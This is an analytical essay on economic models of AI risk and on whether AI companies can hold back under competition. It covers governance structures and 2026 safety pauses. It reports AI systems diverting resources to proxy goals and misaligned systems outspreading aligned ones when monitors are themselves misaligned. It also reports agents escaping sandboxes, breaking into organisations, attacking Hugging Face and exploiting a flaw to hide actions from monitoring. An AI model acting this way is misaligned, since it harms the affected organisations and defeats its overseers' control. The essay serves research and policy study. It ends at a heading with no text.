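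With strong enough feedback, the same economy can settle at different levels of diversion. In Pinter's illustration, the three possible levels are about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity. Useful work is attractive when agents expect others to divert little, because they expect to keep most of their profits, but when they expect others to divert a lot, they expect to lose most of the profit anyway, so they turn to the proxy. The middle level is unstable because small errors in what agents expect move the economy away from it.

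This could make the damage hard to reverse. In the same illustration, agents may divert nothing while ψ, the weight on the proxy, is at most 0.020. Above about 0.027, only the high level of diversion is possible. But high diversion can persist until ψ falls below about 0.017, so undoing the original change in the agents' goals might not be enough to end it. Pinter doesn't model how an economy would move between these outcomes, so this is only a possibility.

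The illustration also uses extreme numbers. A disaster destroys 99% of output, and its probability is about 14% even at the lowest of the three levels. To get more plausible values, Pinter asked four AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, three times each to assess 10,000 hypothetical software firms over a year. Their central answers imply a single outcome in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and the probability of disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Risk feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

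These figures are language models' guesses, not measurements. The language models were estimating how much AI systems misuse resources, which a misaligned model might understate. The low diversion was mostly an input to the economic model, because Pinter had asked the language models how much agents would divert if there were no risk of disaster. Two of the 36 scenarios the language models supplied imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests estimating the economic model from data on real agents.

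### Too much AI capacity, or too little

In a second version of the model, owners decide how much AI capacity to buy. Each owner's effect on wages and on the risk of disaster is tiny, so they ignore it. When all of them expand, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable and price discipline weakens. Agents then divert more, which raises the risk for everyone and encourages further diversion. As long as this feedback isn't too strong, owners in an economy with one industry therefore buy too much AI. In Pinter's example, people would be best off with 14% less capacity than owners buy.

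The opposite can happen when there are two industries. In another example, software agents divert about 61% of their capacity, while agents at consumer-device makers divert only 0.25%. If the device makers buy more AI capacity, they produce more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce, its price rises, and software agents return some of their capacity to useful work. Total diversion falls slightly. The device makers ignore this benefit to others, so they buy too little AI while software firms buy too much. A small expansion in devices made people better off in 25 of the 27 combinations of agents' rewards that Pinter tried. The result doesn't hold if buyers can easily replace one product with the other.

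Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that doesn't work. In the model, owners would buy slightly too much verification if there were no risk of disaster, because when all firms verify more, production grows and wages rise, so each owner gains less than they expected. But people are better off if firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and risk fall.

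Firms may also use the same AI provider. If one controller directs the agents of many firms, it takes into account that diversion endangers all of its clients, which is a reason to divert less, but also that it lowers the wages they pay, which is a reason to divert more. Either effect can be larger, so the model doesn't show whether concentration among AI providers would help.

In Pinter's model economy, all wages and dividends go to people and AI agents can't own anything, so the model can't be used to test the fear that people will lose their property to AI. It shows that an agent with the wrong goals might still do mostly useful work, and that owners can make each other's agents worse by buying more of them.

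### Firms that automate away their own customers

Workers who lose their wages buy less. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), firms can therefore reduce their own profits by replacing workers, even if they all foresee the loss.

Suppose ten identical firms share the same customers equally. One firm saves 6 by replacing a worker who earns 20 with a machine that costs 14. The worker recovers a fifth of the lost pay from another job or from benefits, so their income falls by 16. They spend half of their income on the ten firms' products, so the firms together lose 8 in sales. The firm that replaced the worker bears only a tenth of that loss, 0.8, and is 5.2 better off.

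If every firm replaces its worker, each saves 6 and loses 8 in sales, so each is 2 worse off and ten people lose their jobs. A firm that kept its worker while the other nine replaced theirs would save nothing and still lose 7.2 in sales, so replacing the worker is the better choice whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Davidson hopes leaders can solve by punishing cheats in later rounds. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work among firms, because a firm can't easily observe how much its rivals have automated, and later punishment doesn't undo an investment a rival has already made.

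Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would keep the worker because automating would save it 6 but lose it the full 8. With two firms, each would save 6 and lose only 4 by automating, so both would automate. Even when some automation is good for firms, they can automate too much. In one illustration, machines cost 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Firms in a very competitive industry then automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profit.

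More productive AI widens the gap because each firm expects to take customers from its rivals by producing more, but when all firms do so, none of them gains customers. Falling wages can delay automation by making people cheaper to employ, but once automation begins, each firm still bears only part of the loss it causes.

The study compares six policies. Applied to the ten firms, they work as follows:

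| Policy | Does it reduce excess automation? | Effect among the ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or wage insurance | Partly | If workers recover 60% of lost pay instead of 20%, the shared loss falls from 8 to 4 |
| Universal basic income | No | Everyone has more to spend, but a firm still gains 5.2 by replacing a worker |
| Tax on profits | No | A 30% tax reduces the gain to 3.64, which is still a gain |
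| Shares for workers | Partly | Even if workers received all the profit, a firm would act as if it lost about 1.5 instead of 0.8 |
| Agreement between firms | Only while firms keep to it | Any member gains 5.2 by breaking it |
| Tax on each automated job | Yes | A tax of 7.2 makes the firm bear the full cost of 8, so it keeps the worker |

The result for universal basic income assumes that the money comes from general revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the result doesn't apply to every design, and that such a payment would still raise living standards. The tax on automated jobs would be harder to run than it appears in the table, because an authority would have to find out which jobs firms had automated, and firms might move the work abroad. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the right policy would be a subsidy instead of a tax.

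How serious the trap is depends on what happens to the money that firms save. The main version of the model assumes that owners spend none of it in the industry. If they spend some, the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear. In the ten-firm example, owners would have to spend a third more than the whole saving to replace the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a model with many industries to show a larger problem, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all of them. That seems too confident, because owners and machine makers would also spend money in other industries, which would create income there.

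The clearest sign of the trap would be profits falling across an industry during mass layoffs, because cheaper technology normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say this would take more displacement than has happened so far. They expect to see it first in fragmented industries such as customer support, where thousands of firms are replacing staff at once.

The trap exists only because firms still need workers' spending. If firms sold mostly to one another, as in Critch's production web, the loss of 8 would shrink towards zero. If layoffs start to cost firms less, that could therefore be a bad sign for people's agency.

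### Does competition remove human oversight?

Firms might also compete by letting AI make decisions without waiting for anyone's approval. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms where people review the important decisions, and half from firms where they don't. The supervised firms grow by 8% a year and the others by 10%. After 50 years, the supervised firms have grown 47-fold and the others 117-fold, so the supervised share of output has fallen from half to 28.5%.

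People would then review a much smaller share of the industry's decisions, but human owners wouldn't necessarily have lost anything. The unsupervised firms also have shareholders, and someone who started with 1% of every firm would still own 1% of each. Production would shift to the faster-growing firms, but property law would still determine who receives their income. Owners would be dispossessed only if AI systems could keep part of what they earned, or if shareholders could no longer collect dividends, sell the firm or replace the AI. Beren and Kulveit argue that shareholders' control could fade, but faster growth alone doesn't show that it would.

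How fast the supervised firms' share of output falls depends on the size of the growth gap. With a gap of two percentage points, their share would take about 120 years to fall to 10%, which gives voters and courts a long time to respond. If the unsupervised firms grew by 18% a year instead of 10%, it would take only about 25 years. Nobody has measured this gap for AI, and supervised firms might grow faster if unsupervised firms made expensive mistakes or paid more for insurance.

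*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models AI systems that can keep resources for themselves. In the model, systems that keep more grow faster. Aligned systems leave some of their resources to people, so misaligned systems, which leave nothing, spread if the expected penalty they face is smaller than the share that aligned systems give up.

Suppose aligned systems leave people 20% of their resources. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30% of what those systems have, the expected penalty is 15%, which is less than the 20% that aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems spread. If the monitors catch 80%, the penalty is 24% and a small group of misaligned systems would die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, some of them will also be misaligned and won't catch any. In this example, once more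 than a sixth of the systems are misaligned, they take over. Penalties can also come from customers who leave or developers who retire a system, so market pressure can support alignment as well as weaken it.

### What people could still offer AI

Most of Mohseni's paper is about bargaining between people and AI systems that have goals of their own. Mohseni asks whether their dependence on each other would keep people at least as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only in return for something.

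In the model, the AI's independence is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without people. If that fraction is 70%, human cooperation is worth 30% of the AI's output, and the AI would give up at most 30% of all resources to keep that cooperation. People might need less. If AI makes resources ten times as productive when people use them, people can live as well as before on a tenth of the resources. Trade could then keep them as well off until the AI was 90% independent, provided that a tenth was also enough to keep the human work going. A fully independent AI would have no reason to give up even a tiny share.

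Some economists expect people to keep well-paid work even if AI is better at everything, because AI capacity is limited and will go to more valuable tasks. Mohseni replies that this holds only if what people add is worth more than the resources they need.

People could also lose out much earlier. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if the bargaining failed. If AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, then without an agreement people might have less than they had before AI existed, and they would have to accept poor terms. They might get better terms by threatening to cause the AI losses, but a fixed loss matters less as the AI produces more.

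Some people would have much more influence than others. If several groups can supply the same computer chips, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A group that controls the whole supply can do well for much longer, but everyone else then depends on how that group treats them. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, its owners bargain in its place, which again raises Davidson's worry about concentrated power.

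The main result holds if, as AI becomes more capable, it depends less on people and their threats matter less to it. Mohseni defends these assumptions but doesn't prove them. A separate result, that AI would need to be almost perfectly aligned, also requires AI's appetite for resources to be unlimited. If its goals were limited, partial alignment could be enough, because an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything people have might leave them alone.

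### Firms run by copies of one model

AI will depend on people for longer if it can't run large organisations by itself. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) examine how this could affect firm size. All three have posts at Google DeepMind, though the paper expresses their personal views. Their model separates competence (how well workers do their tasks) from coordination (how well they work together).

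In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which puts more weight on the weaker one:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

Each person alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would easily beat each person in an individual test, but if it coordinated only as well as they do, it would be less productive than the team. AI can therefore do very well on tests without replacing many human organisations.

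Coordination limits how large a firm should grow. If c is the workers' average coordination score, output per worker in the example is highest when the number of workers is

1.75/(1 − c) − 1

The best firm size is 6 workers at a score of 0.75, 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, there is no best size, because each additional worker makes the others more productive. Human teams stay below this threshold, partly because people have limited attention and their own careers to consider. Copies of one AI model, which Kulveit expects to share information instantly, might cross it. Large firms staffed mostly by AI could then suddenly displace many smaller ones.

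If AI replaces people one by one within firms that use both, employment falls gradually and people have time to react. If AI-run firms drive human-run firms out of business, many jobs disappear at once. Neither case requires AI to be better than the best human at every task.

Current AI systems seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, partly because they lost information when handing over work or didn't check it properly. In another study, adding agents reduced performance by 39% to 70% on tasks that required planning steps in order. This research dates from 2025, so newer agents may do better.

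A giant firm in this model only breaks even and can't overcharge, because new firms could enter if there were profits to be made. Customers may therefore benefit. The model leaves out how the firm could use its size outside the market, for example in politics, and whether anyone could still replace it once people had lost the skills to run a rival.

### Counting who decides

Output and income measure influence only indirectly. Moon and Boudreaux try to measure it directly in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), a RAND question-and-answer article, Benjamin Boudreaux raises the problem of how people would notice that they were losing their ability to shape the future.

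The model uses decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to decide. On a board of five people that votes by simple majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up entirely of humans.

Suppose the company gives two of the seats to AI systems. Only one of the ten coalitions is now entirely human, but the AI systems can't decide anything without a person. Replacing just one more person with an AI system ends the humans' power to decide without AI and lets the three AI systems decide on their own.

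Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how many such coalitions there are, how large the smallest ones are and who belongs to them. In their account, AI can reduce people's influence if people lose their votes, if AI gains votes, or if AI chooses which options people consider. In the last case, all five board members could still be human, so counting votes wouldn't reveal the change. An investigator would also have to record who drew up the options.

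The process ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could as easily be people as machines, so its membership matters as much as its size. The model provides a way to detect a loss of influence, but doesn't predict that companies or governments will let that loss happen.

### Which assumptions could be measured

The five models reach different conclusions mainly because they start from different assumptions. Researchers could measure some of these now:

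| Model | Assumption that drives the result | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pinter | Agents value profit as well as a proxy, and people receive all income | How much computing power agents divert, and whether they divert less when useful work pays more |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Displaced workers cut their spending, and each firm bears only part of the loss | Workers' income and spending before and after layoffs, and where owners spend the savings |
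| Mohseni | AI needs people less as it improves, and can keep resources | How much of the work of making chips, supplying power and running data centres still needs people |
| Imas and colleagues | Copies of an AI may escape human limits on coordination | Whether output per agent rises or falls as a team grows from ten agents to a thousand |
| Moon and Boudreaux | Influence depends on which groups can settle a decision | Who can approve, block or propose important decisions, and how this changes over time |

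The spending of laid-off workers is probably the easiest to measure, since governments already collect data on earnings and economists have followed such workers for decades. Coordination is also straightforward to test, although a team that writes software well might fail at running a factory. Diversion is harder to measure because an agent that misuses computing power may also hide the misuse, so researchers would need records that the agent can't alter.

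Formal authority can also be a misleading measure of influence. A manager who approves every recommendation within seconds formally belongs to a decisive coalition but may have no influence in practice. A company could test this by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and recording whether anyone rejects it. It could also have staff run an important process without AI for a day to check that they still can.

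Two important assumptions are much harder to test. Nobody can measure how often economy-wide AI disasters happen until there have been several, so Pinter's risk feedback will depend on judgment for a long time. No experiment could show that a future AI's demand for resources has no limit.

Pinter and Mohseni also disagree about ownership. In Pinter's economy every payment ends up with a person, whereas Mohseni's AI systems can keep what they gain. Governments can partly decide which happens. A law that stops AI from owning property would bring the real economy closer to Pinter's, as long as courts could enforce it. Regulators could also check whether owners can still take back the money their AI systems control.

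## Whether AI companies can hold back when competitors do not

AI developers are a good test of whether companies can put safety first, because they themselves say their products could do enormous harm. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The next month, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

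Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual legal structures meant to protect safety decisions from the pursuit of profit. They also compete with each other, so when one delays, the other has a chance to win customers.

### The race as a game

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a powerful AI model, and each can release it now or hold it back for a year of safety work. In this example, which uses invented numbers, they have a profit of 20 to divide. Each gets 10 if both make the same choice. If only one releases its model now, it gets 16 and the other gets 4. Each early release also adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company 40, so each early release costs A and B an average of 4 each.

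| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| **A releases** | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A is 2 better off releasing early, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both release early and each gets 2, instead of the 10 each would get if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that leads firms to automate their own customers' jobs, but here most of the harm could fall on outsiders. If the disaster cost outsiders 400, each early release would cost them 40 on average.

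An early release gains a company 6 in sales but adds 4 in expected losses from a disaster. If its leaders thought a disaster would cost the company more than 60 instead of 40, they would hold back even if their competitor didn't. Davidson and Shulman expect leaders to notice the danger in time, so they are in effect predicting that leaders will raise their estimate in this way.

Making restraint observable doesn't help in this version of the game, because A gains by releasing even if it knows that B is holding back. It can help if a single early release creates all the danger. Suppose one release raises the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points and a second adds nothing. If B holds back, A now gets 10 by holding back and only 8 by releasing. But if B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and loses 4 by holding back. Each company does best by matching the other, and A should hold back if it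 is more than 75% sure that B will. Independent evaluators working inside both companies could give them that confidence.

The case for slowing down alone also differs between the two versions. In the table, a company that holds back alone cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 10% and gives up 2. If one release creates all the danger, the company gives up 6 and makes nobody safer. Real risks are probably a mixture of the two. A company that doesn't release a model can't cause accidents with it, but it can't stop a competitor from causing accidents with its own.

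Repetition can make restraint stable even in the first version. Suppose the companies face the same choice with every new generation of models, and each will stop holding back for good if the other cheats. A company that cheats gets 12 once and 2 in every later round, while one that keeps its word gets 10 in every round. Keeping its word is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above 20%. Cheating becomes more attractive if the other company is slow to notice. When the chance of another round is 60%, a company does worse by cheating if the other notices within three rounds, but better if the other takes four.

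The threat of later punishment can restrain companies only if no single round decides the contest. A company whose AI could build its own successor might get so far ahead that nobody could punish it afterwards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's share prospectus, thezvi describes this as the core of the company's business plan and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without such self-improvement. A company that believes this has little reason to worry about later rounds.

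Enforcement is simpler because it doesn't require the companies to trust each other. In the table, an expected penalty above 2 would make both hold back. If inspectors caught only half of all early releases, the fine would have to be above 4. Directors who cared about outsiders could have the same effect. They would hold back if they gave other people's losses more than a twentieth of the weight they gave the company's own, since a twentieth of 40 is 2. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to create boards that would do this.

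### What OpenAI's non-profit can block

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It needed more money for computing than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that limited investors' returns. The non-profit's board kept control and had no duty to make money for anyone.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't make anyone stay and work for his replacement. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, so it is better evidence about who held power at the company than about what the board would have done with a dangerous model.

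In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the limits on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had negotiated conditions for the change. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the foundation can also order the company to halt a release.

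These powers are stronger than anything in ordinary company law. Their main weakness is that almost the same people initially sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. The conditions could also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

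### Who controls Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

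The public benefit corporation form lets directors put safety ahead of profit but doesn't force them to. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this form wasn't enough, because it doesn't make directors directly accountable for weighing the public interest. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest, so a member of the public who thinks a model is dangerous has no standing to do so.

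Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its expert trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. The trust now elects four of the seven directors. The summary of Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but the powers in the prospectus are less direct. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, or to vote against releasing a model.

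The trust has been slow to use even this power. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, says the trust "Kinda" elects a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the appointees resigned in May, and the trust hadn't replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally decide a tied vote.

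It is also unclear how easily others could remove the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written well before the prospectus, warned that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. In June 2026 Fortune described investors' power to end the trust by a large majority as a "kill switch". loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

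The listing introduced another way to bypass the trust. The seven founders now jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and thezvi reads the prospectus as letting them overrule the trust if employees agree. The trust could therefore protect Anthropic's mission from outside investors, but it is a much weaker check on the founders. If the founders and most of the staff wanted to release a model because a competitor was about to, the trustees might not be able to stop them.

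The choice of trustees matters too. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may well be good judges of an institution, but none of them became known for work on AI safety, so they would probably depend on Anthropic's own researchers or outside evaluators to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

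### What a stock-market listing changes

Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, quoted by Futurism, argued before the listing that slowing down would become much harder once big investors, index funds and retired people owned shares in AI companies. At Anthropic, these shareholders have little influence over that decision through voting, because the founders' special share outvotes all public shareholders combined, however many shares the company issues. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days.

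Even then, a takeover would be slow. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic's board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so a buyer couldn't replace all the directors at once. Anthropic also warned buyers of its shares that its mission could lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities. Anyone who bought shares after reading that warning will find it hard to challenge such a decision in court.

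Shareholders can still sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of Anthropic's legal form. That didn't appear to happen on the first day, 19 November, when the shares opened at $111.50 after selling for $83 the night before. But one day's trading, before any serious conflict between safety and profit, is weak evidence of how investors would react to a six-month delay. A falling share price would make employees' shares worth less, and they might leave for a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to in 2023.

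Anthropic's bills probably put more pressure on it than its shareholders' votes do. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 times its yearly revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $17 billion. Most of the cloud contracts can't be cancelled, so Anthropic will owe the money even if it doesn't use the computers. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares without normal voting rights, but they still have influence over the company because they are two of its largest suppliers.

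Anthropic can still afford a short pause in training new models. It had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and expected about $79 billion more from the listing. About $70 billion of its purchase and lease commitments is due within a year. It would also keep earning money from its existing models during a pause. Money would become a serious constraint only if the pause lasted long enough for customers to move to better models elsewhere. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company's stronger finances strengthened its resolve to do the right thing. That is plausible for a pause of weeks or months, but Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments rests on the assumption that sales will keep growing fast for years.

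The founders' control lets them hold back but doesn't make it likely that they will. It also leaves the decision to very few people, much as Mark Zuckerberg's votes let him decide for Meta. Their control should reassure anyone who fears that markets will override every human choice, but it is a reason to worry for those who fear that a few people will gain power over everyone else.

### Signs that competition wins

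In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. The new version dropped that promise, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change makes sense in terms of the game, because a company with a long lead loses few customers by waiting. If A's lead meant that releasing early gained it 3 in sales instead of 6, the gain would be less than the 4 it would lose from the risk, and A would hold back without any agreement. But a policy that allows a pause only when the company is far ahead gives no protection in a close race, when companies have the most reason to neglect safety. Anthropic's change is the clearest evidence in 2026 that competition can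 weaken a safety commitment, because the company replaced a written rule with one tied to its competitors' progress.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a newspaper column, Sharma and Monalisa report that he considered both companies irresponsible. He said that AI developers were "gambling with our lives" by competing to build AI that improves itself. In his account, a company can recognise that it is moving too fast and still continue because it expects its competitors to do the same. Some researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he said. Sharma and Monalisa conclude that the decision to continue shouldn't rest with companies that gain by moving first.

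Coxon's account is useful because he worked on the models and describes the reasoning that the game predicts. But it is one person's judgment, and it can't show what Anthropic would have done without competitors. A company may also build quickly because its leaders want the benefits of AI soon, or because they think their own models are safer than anyone else's. If so, reducing competition would slow the company down less than Coxon's account suggests.

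The week after news of his resignation, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Moran quotes his view that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators. Altman publicly agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too.

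Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available in late October. The release is consistent with the essay if slowing down alone is pointless, and thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators even if no other company does, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The essay therefore shows that Anthropic's leader wants a slower race, but not that Anthropic would give up any sales to get one.

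At the listing, Amodei went further. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He did not make this promise conditional on what competitors do. But he specified no test a model must pass and no minimum delay, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether he had broken it.

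### What the companies held back in 2026

Companies did hold back in 2026, usually for a few weeks and usually after something had gone wrong:

| What had happened | What the company did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July | In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until late August |
| Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
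| An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access in September through a configuration error | It paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | It shelved the public release planned for October |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run a model they don't yet trust. In September the company stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, it cut its research environments off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them.

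The agents succeeded in some of the tests. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it strengthened its defences before resuming training on 1 October. The September pause therefore led to repairs, and it stopped people inside OpenAI from using its newest models in the meantime.

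Outsiders could confirm only some of this. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs when they published their findings in October. Outside evaluators can find weaknesses in a single visit, but they need to return to check that the repairs work.

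The pauses came after incidents, so they are weak evidence that a company would pause over a danger that hasn't yet led to one. After a public accident, a company also has commercial reasons to pause. Customers want reassurance, courts and regulators are watching, and another accident would harm the company more than a short delay. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have stopped doing business with it. In terms of the game, an accident raises a company's estimate of how much it would lose from another, which can make holding back for a while the profitable choice.

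The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on internal tests before the public had the model. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the decision at the end of September, when Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5. OpenAI therefore gave up a chance to respond with a new model of its own. Still, the decision does not clearly show that OpenAI sacrificed profit for safety. It had recently suffered two embarrassing escapes, and a model that does not stay within its limits is also a bad product for business customers. The delay may also be short, since thezvi was already expecting a version 6.2 in October.

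The direct cost of the training pauses was probably small. OpenAI kept selling its released models, and 11 days is about 3% of a year. The company may have lost more in research time than in sales, since it couldn't use its best models internally, but it hasn't given a figure for either. A pause that costs little can still prevent an accident, but it doesn't show what the company would do if pausing meant losing a tenth of its customers.

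### A White House accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

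Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe four layers of control in the one-page accord. Each company monitors its models during training and use to keep them from hacking other systems or helping with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board reads the auditors' reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

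The accord does not cover how fast companies may build new models. It also has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". In the game, a penalty has to be above 2 to change what the companies do, and the accord's penalty is zero. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so competitors may not learn whether the company is keeping its word. Publishing the auditors' findings could help companies that would hold back if they were sure others were doing so.

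The administration began to set dates on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for their internal controls by the end of the year. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then. The accord had survived its first two months and become more specific, but the commitments were still voluntary and none of the deadlines had passed at the time of the meeting.

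Existing law may put more pressure on companies than the accord does. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A federal task force is considering how to hold AI companies liable for wrongdoing under existing law. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. If a court awarded large damages, companies would face the penalty that the accord lacks, even if they never signed it. But damages come after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed much of the economy.

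Competition law could also hinder restraint. Competitors who agree to delay their products may look like a cartel, as Critch noted in explaining why boards in his scenario couldn't agree to slow down. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors. His concern is reasonable, since the biggest developers can afford auditors more easily than new companies can. Congress could deal with both problems by setting the rules itself and applying them to every developer above a certain size, but the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for broad federal legislation.

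### What would show that restraint survives a loss

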